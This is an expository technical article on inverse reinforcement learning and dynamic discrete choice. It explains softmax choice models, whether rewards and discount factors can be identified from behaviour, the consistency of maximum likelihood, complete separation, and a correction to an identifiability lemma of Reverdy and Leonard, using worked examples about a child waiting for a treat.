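# Recovering Rewards and Discount Factors from Softmax Choices: Identifiability and Maximum Likelihood in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

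## The problem of inferring rewards and patience from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Economists have worked on almost the same inverse problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, which covers models of agents who choose among a few options with future consequences.

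This problem arises for economists who study how workers pick job offers or how physicians trade risk against benefit, and for engineers who want to extract a reward function from expert helicopter pilots (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) name Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

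Choices between rewards at different times depend on patience as well as on how much each reward is valued. Someone who turns down a small reward today for a bigger one next month may value the bigger one very highly or may not mind waiting. Both explanations can fit the choice equally well, and the problem is to determine when they can be distinguished, even with unlimited data.

### States, actions and policies

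Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each period it is delayed, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two periods counts for 8.1 now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The inverse problem is to recover r from the policy and the transition probabilities, and a harder version is to recover γ as well.

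An agent that maximises perfectly always takes the best action in each state, so its choices show which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out the degenerate case: if the reward is constant, every action is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. A model of perfect maximisers also fits real data badly, because people in the same recorded state do different things and the model gives probability zero to all but one of their actions. Both literatures therefore build noise into the choice.

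### Two routes to the softmax rule

Machine learning usually adds the noise as a preference. In each period the agent receives its reward plus λ times the entropy of its own action probabilities, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely, so the bonus pays the agent for spreading its choices. The number λ > 0 is the temperature. Let V(s) stand for the most the agent can expect from state s onwards, bonus included, and let

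Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

stand for the value of taking action a first and behaving optimally afterwards. In state s the agent now has to pick probabilities q(a), summing to one, that maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σ q(a) log q(a).

Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives Q(s,a) − λ log q(a) − λ = η, where η is the Lagrange multiplier on the sum and has the same value for every action. So log q(a) equals Q(s,a)/λ up to a constant, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes the constant:

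π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), with the sum over all actions b.

This is action-level softmax. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives the soft value, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ). Combining this with the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation, which has V on both sides. For γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, because each round of substitution multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. A given r and γ therefore imply exactly one policy.

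The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of two choice probabilities, so the log-odds of choosing a over b in state s are (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/λ. Choices therefore give information about rewards and patience only through these differences in value.

Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent has a taste for randomness. In their model, each action in each period carries a small extra payoff ε(a) that the agent sees but the observer does not, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Its choices therefore look random only to the observer. The formula follows if the shocks ε(a) are independent across actions and periods and have a Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution with scale λ. A standard Gumbel variable has the distribution function exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that the totals Q(s,a) + ε(a) all lie below x is the product of their distribution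 functions, and multiplying these adds up terms proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ) in the exponent, so the largest total also has a Gumbel distribution. The probability that action a has the largest total is the softmax probability, and if the shocks average zero, the mean of the largest total is the soft value.

The entropy bonus also appears in the model with random shocks. An agent takes an unattractive action only when the shock in its favour is large, and the average shock on an action, given that the agent took it, is −λ log π(a|s). Averaged over actions, this is λ times the entropy. Rawat and Rust therefore interpret the bonus as the expected value of rewards that the agent observes and the analyst does not, and they find it unclear why anyone should care about entropy for its own sake. The disagreement is only about interpretation. Kang proves that, with mean-zero shocks of unit scale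 and λ = 1, the shock model and the entropy-regularised model give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed paths. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also treats the two models as mathematically the same. Results about identification therefore apply in both fields, including negative ones. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) takes γ as known because observed choices do not determine it without further assumptions or other information.

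The Gumbel assumption is made for convenience, since normally distributed shocks, which many would find more natural, give no closed formula. The assumption that shocks are independent over time rules out a mood that lasts from one period to the next. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and attribute them to computational demands.

### Temperature and the scale of rewards

As λ approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as λ grows, its choices approach uniformly random. But an observer cannot measure λ separately from the rewards. If every reward and λ are multiplied by ten, every Q and V also grows tenfold, so Q/λ and the policy stay the same. An agent with strong preferences and a lot of noise can therefore behave just like one with weak preferences and little noise. Choices depend on r and λ only through the ratio r/λ, so the usual practice is to set λ =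 1 and measure rewards in units of noise. This loses no generality for a single agent, but saying that several agents have "the same rewards" then assumes that their rewards are the same relative to each agent's own noise.

### A child who can wait

For example, a child can take a treat worth r = 1 now, or wait d periods for one worth R = 2. The child's discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Waiting has value γ^d R and taking the treat now has value r, so the log-odds of waiting are γ^d R − r. For a wait of one period, the log-odds are 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so the probability of waiting is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69.0%.

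This example depends on two assumptions, one of which is that waiting itself has zero reward. If the child finds waiting boring, with a reward of −0.3, the log-odds fall to 0.5, and an observer who didn't know about the boredom would attribute the drop to impatience or a less attractive treat.

The example also assumes that the child makes no choice during the wait. If the child commits at the start to waiting two periods, the log-odds of waiting are 0.81 × 2 − 1 = 0.62, which gives a probability of 65.0%. If the child can instead take the small treat halfway through, the soft value at that point is log(e^1 + e^1.8) = 2.17, which is worth 1.95 at the start after discounting by one period. The log-odds of waiting at the start are then 1.95 − 1 = 0.95, and the probability is 72.2%. The probability rises even though the treats and the child's patience are the same, because under softmax an additional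 choice always adds some value.

### Noise over actions and noise over paths

Another widely used softmax model is similar enough to the first to cause confusion. Path-level softmax assigns probabilities to whole paths through the environment instead of single actions, with each path's probability proportional to the exponential of its discounted total reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents the standard derivation, which considers all distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average features, such as distance travelled or number of turns, and selects the one with the greatest entropy. This distribution has the exponential form above, and the analyst fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood. When the environment is random, the formula also multiplies each path's exponential term by the probabilities of the path's transitions.

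The two models agree for the child committed to its choice. More generally, they agree if transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes for finite horizons. This is because, with γ = 1 and λ = 1, the log-probability of an action is r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). Adding these terms along a path cancels every intermediate V and leaves the total reward minus a constant.

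The action-level and path-level models disagree when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure payment of 1 and a fair coin toss for 2 or nothing. Both have an expected reward of 1, so an action-level agent picks each half the time. Under the path-level model, the sure payment has weight e ≈ 2.72 and the toss has weight ½e² + ½ ≈ 4.19, so the agent picks the toss 60.7% of the time. The model also implies that the agent wins 88% of those tosses, as though it could influence the coin. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropy in the agent's actions and the entropy in the environment's transitions, so a model that maximises this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximising only the entropy of the actions, given what the agent knows at the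 time, removes this bias and leads back to action-level softmax.

Suppose an analyst nevertheless fits the path-level model to the action-level agent. With unlimited data, the analyst sees the sure payment in half the cases, a win in a quarter and a loss in a quarter. The path-level model can match these frequencies perfectly, but only by giving all three outcomes the same reward. Cao and colleagues show more generally that once rewards may vary with time, the path-level fit reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, but the fitted "reward" is the true reward mixed with the change in future value. They add that such a reward need not carry over to agents who face different transition probabilities.

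Discounting also separates the models, even without any randomness, and this difference matters more for what follows. Suppose an agent chooses every period between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and neither affects anything later. In the action-level model, the log-odds of the better action are 1 in every period whatever the discount factor γ, so the agent takes it 73.1% of the time and its choices contain no information about γ. In the path-level model, the reward in period t is weighted by γ^t, so the log-odds are γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the better action 73.1% of the time at first, then 71.1%, then 69.2%, and an analyst can infer γ from the rate of decline. This inference depends entirely on the model's assumption that later choices are noisier. There is no obvious reason to expect real agents' choices to get noisier with time since whatever date the recording happened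 to start.

### What more data can and cannot do

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability the model gives to the observed data if that value is true. For softmax choices with known transition probabilities, it is the product of π(a|s) over all recorded choices, up to a factor that does not depend on r or γ. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter value that maximizes this product. If the child waits in 690 of 1,000 trials, the likelihood is highest when the probability of waiting is 0.69, which means γR − r = 0.80.

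But many triples of r, R and γ satisfy that equation. Even if r = 1 is known, a child with γ = 0.9 and R = 2 is indistinguishable from one with γ = 0.6 and R = 3, since both products are 1.8. The two settings are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same distribution of behaviour. A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values give the same distribution over the data. Rewards, the discount factor and transition probabilities determine the policy, and Rawat and Rust frame identification as the question of whether the policy also determines them.

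Identifiability depends on the model and the kind of data, not on the sample size. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows without limit, and no estimator can be consistent for a parameter that is not identifiable. Suppose one were consistent for the child's γ. In a large enough sample, its estimate would almost certainly lie between 0.8 and 1.0 if the truth were γ = 0.9 and R = 2, and between 0.5 and 0.7 if the truth were γ = 0.6 and R = 3. But the data have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimate, which is a function of the data, does too. This is a contradiction, because the intervals do not overlap and the estimate cannot almost certainly lie in both.

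An analyst can still learn the policy. Cao and colleagues note that if the agent keeps returning to every state, the observed share of visits to a state in which it took a given action converges to the true probability. But the policy does not determine the reward, because they also prove that the same policy is compatible with any value function. When a parameter is identifiable, maximum likelihood estimates converge to it under some further conditions.

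### Imitation and prediction

The ambiguity is harmless when a robot only has to copy an expert in the expert's own workshop, because any reward function that reproduces the expert's policy there will do. It matters when the environment is about to change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change with their conditions, so a model of the rules alone will mispredict the effect of a new economic policy. Rawat and Rust give a Danish example. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to extrapolate from. Economists who wanted to predict the effect of a lower tax therefore had to estimate what car owners wanted and then compute how they would behave under untried taxes.

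Both children wait 69.0% of the time when the delay is one period, but the predictions for them differ at other delays. If the delay is two periods, the child with γ = 0.9 and R = 2 waits 65.0% of the time, while the child with γ = 0.6 and R = 3 waits only 52.0% of the time. If the larger treat is available immediately, the second child is now more likely to choose it, doing so 88.1% of the time compared with 73.1% for the first.

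## Estimating the weights in a one-shot softmax choice

When an agent's choices don't affect its future, the discount factor plays no part in them, so the analyst only has to estimate how much the agent values each property of its options. In *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, Reverdy and Leonard (2015) study this one-shot problem and look for conditions under which maximum likelihood recovers the agent's values. They are motivated by automation that must work alongside people, and one of their examples is an air traffic controller deciding how to allocate aircraft for takeoff.

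### Values that are linear in known features

The agent chooses among m options. The analyst describes option i by a list of known numbers x_i, called its features. The option's value is a weighted sum of its features, Q_i = θ·x_i. Under the softmax rule, the agent picks option i with probability p_i proportional to exp(θ·x_i).

For a commuter choosing a route, the features might be minutes and dollars, and the unknown weights θ would measure how much the commuter minds each extra minute or dollar. The same weights apply to every route. In the related multinomial logistic regression model, a single list of features describes the whole situation and each option has its own weights.

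The weights absorb the temperature. If the analyst knows the value V_i of every option but not the temperature λ, then V_i is the single feature and its weight is 1/λ. The model stays linear if the agent becomes less noisy over time on a schedule such as λ = ν/log t with ν unknown, because the feature is then V_i log t and its weight is 1/ν. A commuter's weights are also divided by the temperature, but their ratio, the dollars the commuter would pay to save a minute, does not depend on it.

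### A likelihood with a single peak

For n recorded choices, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_k [θ·x_chosen − log Σ_i exp(θ·x_i)],

where k runs over the choices and each choice has its own set of features. Its gradient is Σ_k [x_chosen − x̄], where x̄ = Σ p_i x_i is the average of the features that the model expects in that choice. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the fitted weights reproduce the average features of the options the agent took.

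Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H(θ) = −Σ_k Σ_i p_i (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ.

Each inner sum is the covariance matrix of the features across the options, weighted by the choice probabilities. The curvature in any direction c, cᵀHc, is therefore minus a sum of variances of c·x_i across the options. Variances are never negative, so the curvature is never positive and the log-likelihood is concave. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so an optimiser cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

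Suppose a child can have either of two treats immediately, one of size 1 and one of size 2, and gives size a weight of θ = 1. The log-odds of choosing the larger treat are 1, so the child takes it 73.1% of the time. If an observer sees the child take the larger treat in 731 of 1,000 choices, the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero where 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) = 0.731, and the estimate of θ is log(731/269) = 1.00.

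### Features that choices cannot reveal

A flat function is also concave, so concavity alone does not guarantee a unique maximum. Reverdy and Leonard illustrate this with data in which every feature of every option is zero. The agent then picks each option with probability 1/m for any θ, so the likelihood is the same everywhere. The model has not changed, but its parameters cannot be estimated from these data.

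They propose a condition on the features to exclude such cases. They write the features of options 1 to m−1 as the columns of a matrix X, set the last column to zero, and require E[XXᵀ] to be positive definite, meaning that cᵀE[XXᵀ]c > 0 for every nonzero c. They claim in a lemma that the weights are then identifiable.

The lemma is wrong as stated. Suppose all three of a commuter's routes cost $2. The fare adds 2θ to the value of each route and cancels from the choice probabilities, so a commuter who hates paying chooses the same way as one who doesn't care. But X is (2, 2, 0) and XXᵀ is 8, so the condition holds even though θ can't be identified. The condition can also fail when θ is identifiable. If the first of two routes is free and the second costs $3, X is (0, 0), but the log-odds of the second route are 3θ, which determines θ. Listing the two routes in the opposite order would make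 the condition hold.

The proof mistakenly treats the probability of an option as a function of only its own value Q_i, and then shows that different weights give different values. But softmax probabilities stay the same when every value rises by the same amount, so different values can give the same probabilities. Newey and McFadden use a similar argument for probit, a model of yes-or-no outcomes, in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a standard econometrics reference. The argument works for probit because the probability of a yes depends on a single weighted sum.

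Subtracting the features of option m from those of every option before forming X fixes this. The last column is then zero, and the others contain only differences between options. The corrected condition is equivalent to requiring that the expected covariance matrix of the features across options be positive definite. This is necessary and sufficient for identifying θ. If θ and θ′ predict the same choices, they give the same log-odds between every pair of options, so (θ − θ′)·(x_i − x_j) = 0 throughout, and θ − θ′ is a direction in which the features never vary across options. Conversely, moving θ in such a direction changes no probability. An analyst can check the condition before knowing θ by weighting all options equally, because a variance under any positive weights is zero only if all the values are equal.

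The error affects one of Reverdy and Leonard's own examples, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each choice, the agent adjusts the value V_i of the option it took by α times the prediction error δ, which is the reward it received minus the reward it expected. They propose V_i and δ as the features, with weights 1/λ and α/λ. In their model, δ is the same for every option, so it cancels and the choices contain no information about the learning rate α. Setting the second feature to δ for the option just taken and to zero for the others would match the learning rule and make it possible to estimate α.

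Working with differences also raises the minimum amount of data needed. Reverdy and Leonard require m·n to be at least the number of weights, but a choice among m options provides only m−1 independent differences. With two options and ten weights, the minimum is therefore ten choices rather than five.

Analysts can still use a fact about the whole situation, such as rain, if it affects some options more than others. For example, they can multiply rain by walking distance, which differs between routes. Stata's *cmclogit*, a command that fits this choice model, treats variables that differ across options separately from variables that differ only between cases. A model with only the second kind is equivalent to multinomial logistic regression, with separate weights for each option.

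### Why the estimates converge

Let L_n(θ) be the average log-likelihood of n choices and L(θ) its expected value under the true weights θ₀. Newey and McFadden prove that the maximiser of L_n converges in probability to θ₀ if L is continuous and has its only maximum at θ₀, the set of allowed parameters is compact (closed and bounded, for a finite list of weights), and L_n converges uniformly to L, meaning that the largest gap between them over the set shrinks to zero.

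Once L_n and L differ by less than ε everywhere, L at the estimate is at least L_n at the estimate minus ε. The estimate maximises L_n, so L_n there is at least L_n(θ₀), which is at least L(θ₀) − ε. L at the estimate is therefore within 2ε of its maximum, L(θ₀). Since L is continuous and has a single maximiser on a compact set, the estimate must be close to θ₀ when ε is small.

For maximum likelihood, identifiability is enough to make the maximum of L unique, provided the expected log-likelihood is finite. The logarithm is strictly concave, so the average of a logarithm is below the logarithm of the average unless the quantity is constant. If p(θ) is the probability that θ gives to the observed choice, then

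L(θ) − L(θ₀) = E log[p(θ)/p(θ₀)] < log E[p(θ)/p(θ₀)] = log 1 = 0

for any θ that predicts different behaviour. The average ratio is 1 because weighting it by p(θ₀) leaves the sum of p(θ) over all options.

Compactness is awkward in practice because it requires known bounds on the weights, but concavity removes the need for it. Newey and McFadden show that if L_n is concave and θ₀ lies in the interior of a convex parameter set, it is enough for L_n to converge to L at each point. If a concave function is higher at the centre of a sphere than anywhere on its surface, it is also higher there than anywhere outside the sphere. *Concavity and Estimation* (Haberman, 1989) gives simplified conditions of this kind for estimators that maximise averages of concave functions. Linear softmax meets these conditions, and maximum likelihood is therefore consistent, when the choices are independent draws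 from the model, the features have finite second moments and their expected covariance across options is positive definite.

Consistency does not require concavity, although Reverdy and Leonard present identification and concavity together as the properties that guarantee convergence. Newey and McFadden's example is the Cauchy distribution with unknown centre and spread. Even in large samples, its log-likelihood can have many points where the slope is zero, yet the global maximum is consistent over any compact set that contains the true parameters. Without concavity, however, an analyst has no assurance of having found that maximum. Newey and McFadden advise starting the search from several places and keeping the best result, because their theorem does not cover a local peak.

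### How precise the estimates are

For large n, the estimate is approximately normal with mean θ₀ and covariance matrix J⁻¹/n, where J is the expected covariance matrix of the features across options, with each option weighted by its true choice probability. The same kind of matrix as J determines whether the weights are identifiable.

Near the peak, the estimation error is roughly J⁻¹ times the average gradient at θ₀, because J measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. The gradient from one choice is x_chosen − x̄, which has mean zero and whose covariance is also J. The covariance of the error is therefore J⁻¹ J J⁻¹/n = J⁻¹/n. Under misspecification, when the data come from outside the assumed model, the curvature and the gradient covariance generally differ, and this simplification fails.

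In the example of the two treats, J is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. After 1,000 choices the standard error is 1/√197 = 0.071, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.14. If the treats differed in size by 2, J would be 0.42 and the standard error would fall to 0.049. But with a difference of 10, the child would almost always take the larger treat, so J would be only 0.0045 and the standard error would rise to 0.47. Choices are most informative about θ when the agent has a clear preference but still errs fairly often.

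Reverdy and Leonard tested the theory by simulating choices among ten options, using a single weight with a true value of 4. They drew the features from a standard normal distribution and repeated the simulation 100 times for each sample size. As the sample grew, the average estimate converged to 4 and the distribution of estimates approached the predicted normal curve.

### An agent that always picks the best option

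If the child takes the larger treat in all n choices, the likelihood is (1/(1 + e^(−θ)))^n, which keeps rising as the weight θ grows. Any finite weight leaves some probability of taking the smaller treat, and a larger weight reduces it, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

Statisticians call this complete separation. UCLA OARC's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* takes its definition from Albert and Anderson's *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (1984), which requires that some vector sort every observation into its correct group. For choices, this means that some set of weights ranks the chosen option first every time. Multiplying those weights by ten fits the data even better. A single weight can also diverge while the others stay finite. If a commuter often has a toll road available and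 never takes it, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on tolls falls towards minus infinity.

Separation can occur even when the covariance is positive definite and the log-likelihood is strictly concave, since a strictly concave function can keep rising without reaching a maximum. Reverdy and Leonard infer from convexity that their optimiser will converge, but that inference also requires a finite maximum to exist. In their one-weight simulation, the estimate is infinite after the first choice if the agent picks the option with the largest feature. Software may give no warning. SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* notes that its procedure does not check whether the estimates exist in conditional logistic regression, whose likelihood has the same form as the one here. The analyst may then see only a large number that depends on when the optimiser stopped.

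For a softmax agent with finite weights, the problem becomes less likely as data accumulate, because the agent eventually makes mistakes. A child who takes the larger treat 73.1% of the time has a 4.4% chance of doing so ten times running and practically no chance of doing so a hundred times. Mistakes take longer to appear when preferences are stronger. At log-odds of 5, an agent still has a 51% chance of making none in 100 choices. A perfect maximiser never makes mistakes, so no amount of data produces a finite estimate. Its choices can still narrow down the ratios between the weights, because only some ratios rank every chosen option first.

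An analyst can make the estimate finite by adding a prior, a distribution that gives very large weights low probability. Reverdy and Leonard mention this variant, though not as a remedy for separation. The prior then largely determines the size of the estimate. For a child who takes the larger treat in each of 100 trials, a normal prior centred on zero gives θ = 3.36 if its standard deviation is 1 and θ = 7.23 if its standard deviation is 10.

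### Nonlinear values and human search

Many models of behaviour are not linear in their unknowns. One example is Reverdy and Leonard's main application, a model of people doing a multi-armed bandit task, in which they choose repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. The modelled agent starts with a belief about the payoffs, described by a mean μ₀, a variance σ₀² and a length scale that measures how similar it expects neighbouring options to be. It updates this belief after each reward and values an option by its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. Its softmax temperature at the t-th choice is ν/log t.

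To estimate μ₀, σ₀² and ν, they guess values for the prior mean and variance, fix the length scale, and replace the value function with its first-order Taylor expansion around the guess. The result is linear in three weights. The first is 1/ν, and the second is the difference between the true μ₀ and the guess, divided by ν. The third is the difference between the true and guessed ratios of the reward noise variance to σ₀², also divided by ν. Dividing the second and third weights by the first recovers the belief.

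With this expansion, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to be consistent, as Reverdy and Leonard acknowledge, because the fitted model only approximates the one that produced the data. Newey and McFadden's basic theorems for maximum likelihood also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, which a learner's choices are not. In simulations of an agent with strong beliefs (true μ₀ = 200, σ₀² = 1), the method still found the correct weights within 100 choices, both with guesses of 150 and 2 and with guesses of 250 and 0.5. For an agent with a vague prior (σ₀² = 1,000), whose first 100 choices were mostly random, the confidence intervals for the first two weights were many orders of magnitude wider than the weights.

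The human data came from an online game in which each player made 90 choices on a ten-by-ten grid of squares. Reverdy and Leonard analysed 326 players, 206 on a reward landscape with one peak and 120 on a harder one with two. They classified 70 players as high performers based on how slowly they accumulated losses relative to the best square, and fitted the high and low performers separately, using different guesses for each group.

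| Players | Number | ν | σ₀² | First weight (standard deviation) | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers, one peak | 153 | 2.78 | 4.54 | 0.360 (90.4) | −338 |
| Low performers, two peaks | 103 | 3.97 | 5.42 | 0.252 (1.32) | −331 |
| High performers, one peak | 53 | 25.5 | 332,000 | 0.0393 (0.00118) | −273 |
| High performers, two peaks | 17 | 29.5 | 335,000 | 0.0339 (0.00104) | −271 |

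Clicking at random would give a log-likelihood of −414 over 90 choices. On the one-peak landscape, the geometric mean probability of a high performer's choices under the fitted model is 4.8%, compared with 2.3% for a low performer's and 1% for random clicks. Reverdy and Leonard conclude that high performers explore more, because their noise and initial uncertainty are both larger. They also find that high performers' parameters differ significantly between the landscapes, while low performers' do not.

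The comparison between high and low performers is less certain than the point estimates suggest. On the one-peak landscape, the standard deviation of the low performers' first weight is about 250 times the weight, so the data barely constrain their ν, estimated at 2.78. The linear approximation may also be inaccurate, because it requires the estimated variance ratio to stay close to the guess. For high performers, the estimate of σ₀² was about a third of the initial guess of one million, which triples the ratio. The better fit for high performers is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on interpreting each parameter literally.

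### Where a discount factor breaks the linear form

When the discount factor and transition probabilities are known, the log-likelihood of the path-level model is concave in the reward weights, because an analyst can treat each path as an option and use its discounted feature totals as its features.

When the discount factor is unknown, the log-likelihood need not be concave, because the discount factor multiplies other unknowns. In the waiting example with r = 1 and a delay of one period, the observationally equivalent pairs γ = 0.9, R = 2 and γ = 0.6, R = 3 give log-odds of 0.8, but their midpoint, γ = 0.75, R = 2.5, gives 0.875. If the true log-odds are 0.8, the expected log-likelihood is at its maximum at the first two pairs and lower at their midpoint, so it is not concave in γ and R. Treating the product γR as a single weight restores concavity, but then only the product can be estimated.

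With action-level softmax over several periods, the value of an action includes the soft value V of the next state, which depends on both the rewards and γ. Even with γ fixed, V is a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so action values are not linear in the reward weights. Reverdy and Leonard's theorem therefore does not cover joint estimation of the rewards and the discount factor, although a later paper on joint estimation cites their paper. Newey and McFadden's general theorem can cover it, but only if the rewards and the discount factor are identifiable.

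## One agent in one environment fits every discount factor

The rewards and discount factor of an action-level softmax agent are not identifiable from its behaviour in a single environment. For every discount factor γ in [0, 1), there are rewards that reproduce that behaviour exactly.

To see that a shortage of data is not to blame, suppose the analyst already knows every choice probability π(a|s) and every transition probability.

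### Any value function fits the policy

Cao and colleagues first treat γ as known. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. They prove that exactly one reward function gives the agent the policy π and the soft value v:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a],

where E[v(s′)|s,a] is the average of v over the next state.

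To check this, give the agent this reward and guess that its soft value is v. The value of action a is then r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)|s,a], and the terms for the future cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft value that follows from these Qs is

λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. The guess therefore solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The softmax probabilities are proportional to π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), and the second factor is the same for every action in a state, so the agent's policy is π.

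Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness step directly. Let g(s) be the gap between the agent's soft value and v(s), divided by λ. Substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s′)|s,a]).

An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so in the state where g is smallest, min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ < 1, min g can't be negative. If max g were positive, the right side in the state where g is largest would be at most exp(γ max g). That would require max g ≤ γ max g, which is impossible for γ < 1. The gap g is therefore zero in every state.

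Each choice of v gives one compatible reward function, and the formula covers every such reward. If a reward r with soft value V produces the policy π, rearranging log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ gives the same formula with v = V.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n rewards undetermined, which matches the n values v(s). In the waiting example, the analyst is trying to infer three rewards (for taking the small treat, for waiting and for receiving the larger treat) from one observed probability.

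Two compatible rewards with the same γ differ by

Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)|s,a],

where Φ is the difference between their soft values. Machine learning researchers call this potential shaping. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it preserves the best actions of a perfect maximiser in every environment. It works because the agent pays γΦ(s′) on average for heading to the next state and receives Φ(s′) when it gets there, which is worth exactly γΦ(s′) at the time of the choice. What remains is Φ(s), which the agent receives whatever it does. Kang proves the softmax case this way, by showing that shaping adds Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s and so leaves the differences alone.

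For a perfect maximiser in one fixed environment, many reward changes besides shaping leave the best action best. A softmax agent's probabilities also determine how much better one action is than another, which rules out every change except shaping as long as γ is known.

### Trading patience for rewards

Now let the discount factor be unknown too, and return to λ = 1. Suppose the agent really has reward r, discount factor γ and soft value V. For any other discount factor γ′, define

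r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ′) E[V(s′)|s,a].

Try V as the soft value of an agent with r′ and γ′. Its action values are

Q′(s,a) = r′(s,a) + γ′ E[V(s′)|s,a] = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)|s,a] = Q(s,a).

The Q-values are unchanged, so their log-sum-exp is still V. V therefore solves the new soft Bellman equation, and the policy is the same. If γ′ is smaller than γ, the second agent gives less weight to the value of future states, but an added immediate reward for moving towards valuable states offsets this.

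The child in the waiting example has γ = 0.9 and R = 2, and waits 69.0% of the time. The larger treat is worth 2 on arrival, so a child with γ′ = 0.5 behaves identically if waiting itself pays 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The log-odds are then 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, as before. Perhaps this child likes anticipating a treat. A child with γ′ = 0.5 who gets nothing from waiting also fits, if the larger treat is worth 3.6 to it, since 0.5 × 3.6 − 1 = 0.8. Here the formula for r′ combines with shaping, which raises the value of the treat's arrival by 1.6. The complete set of alternatives to (r, γ) is

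r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ′) E[V(s′)|s,a] + Φ(s) − γ′ E[Φ(s′)|s,a],

for any γ′ in [0, 1) and any Φ.

One reward function fits the agent's choices at every discount factor. Setting v = 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which doesn't depend on γ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses this log-policy reward as a convenient stand-in for the unknown true reward. The agent's expected reward in each state is −H, where H is the entropy of its choices, and the entropy bonus of H cancels it. Every state therefore has a value of zero, so the discount factor doesn't affect the agent's choices. For the child, the rewards are log 0.690 = −0.37 for waiting, log 0.310 = −1.17 for taking the small treat, and log 1 = 0 for receiving the larger one. A child with these rewards dislikes both options and gets nothing from the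 larger treat, but still waits 69.0% of the time.

Ruling out strange rewards of this kind does not necessarily help. A common restriction is that the reward depends on the state alone. For a known γ, this can be powerful. Kang's condition for identifying r(s) up to a constant amounts to requiring that no function Φ, other than a constant, have an expected next value that is the same for every action in each state. But when γ is unknown, the reward

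r′(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1) V(s)

fits for any γ′ strictly between 0 and 1, and it too depends only on the state. The agent's soft value becomes (γ/γ′)V. Multiplying that by γ′ gives γV, so the future contributes exactly as much to each action's value as before. The restriction excludes only γ′ = 0, and only if the agent's choices are not uniformly random, because an agent that ignores the future and gets the same reward from every action has nothing to choose between.

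Partial knowledge of the rewards can narrow the range of possible discount factors. Suppose the analyst knows that the small treat is worth 1, that the larger one is worth at most 3, and that the child doesn't enjoy waiting. A waiting rate of 69.0% then requires γR to be at least 1.8. Since R is at most 3, the identified set for γ shrinks from [0, 1) to [0.6, 1). More observations of the same choice would not shrink it further.

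### Scale, shaping and discounting

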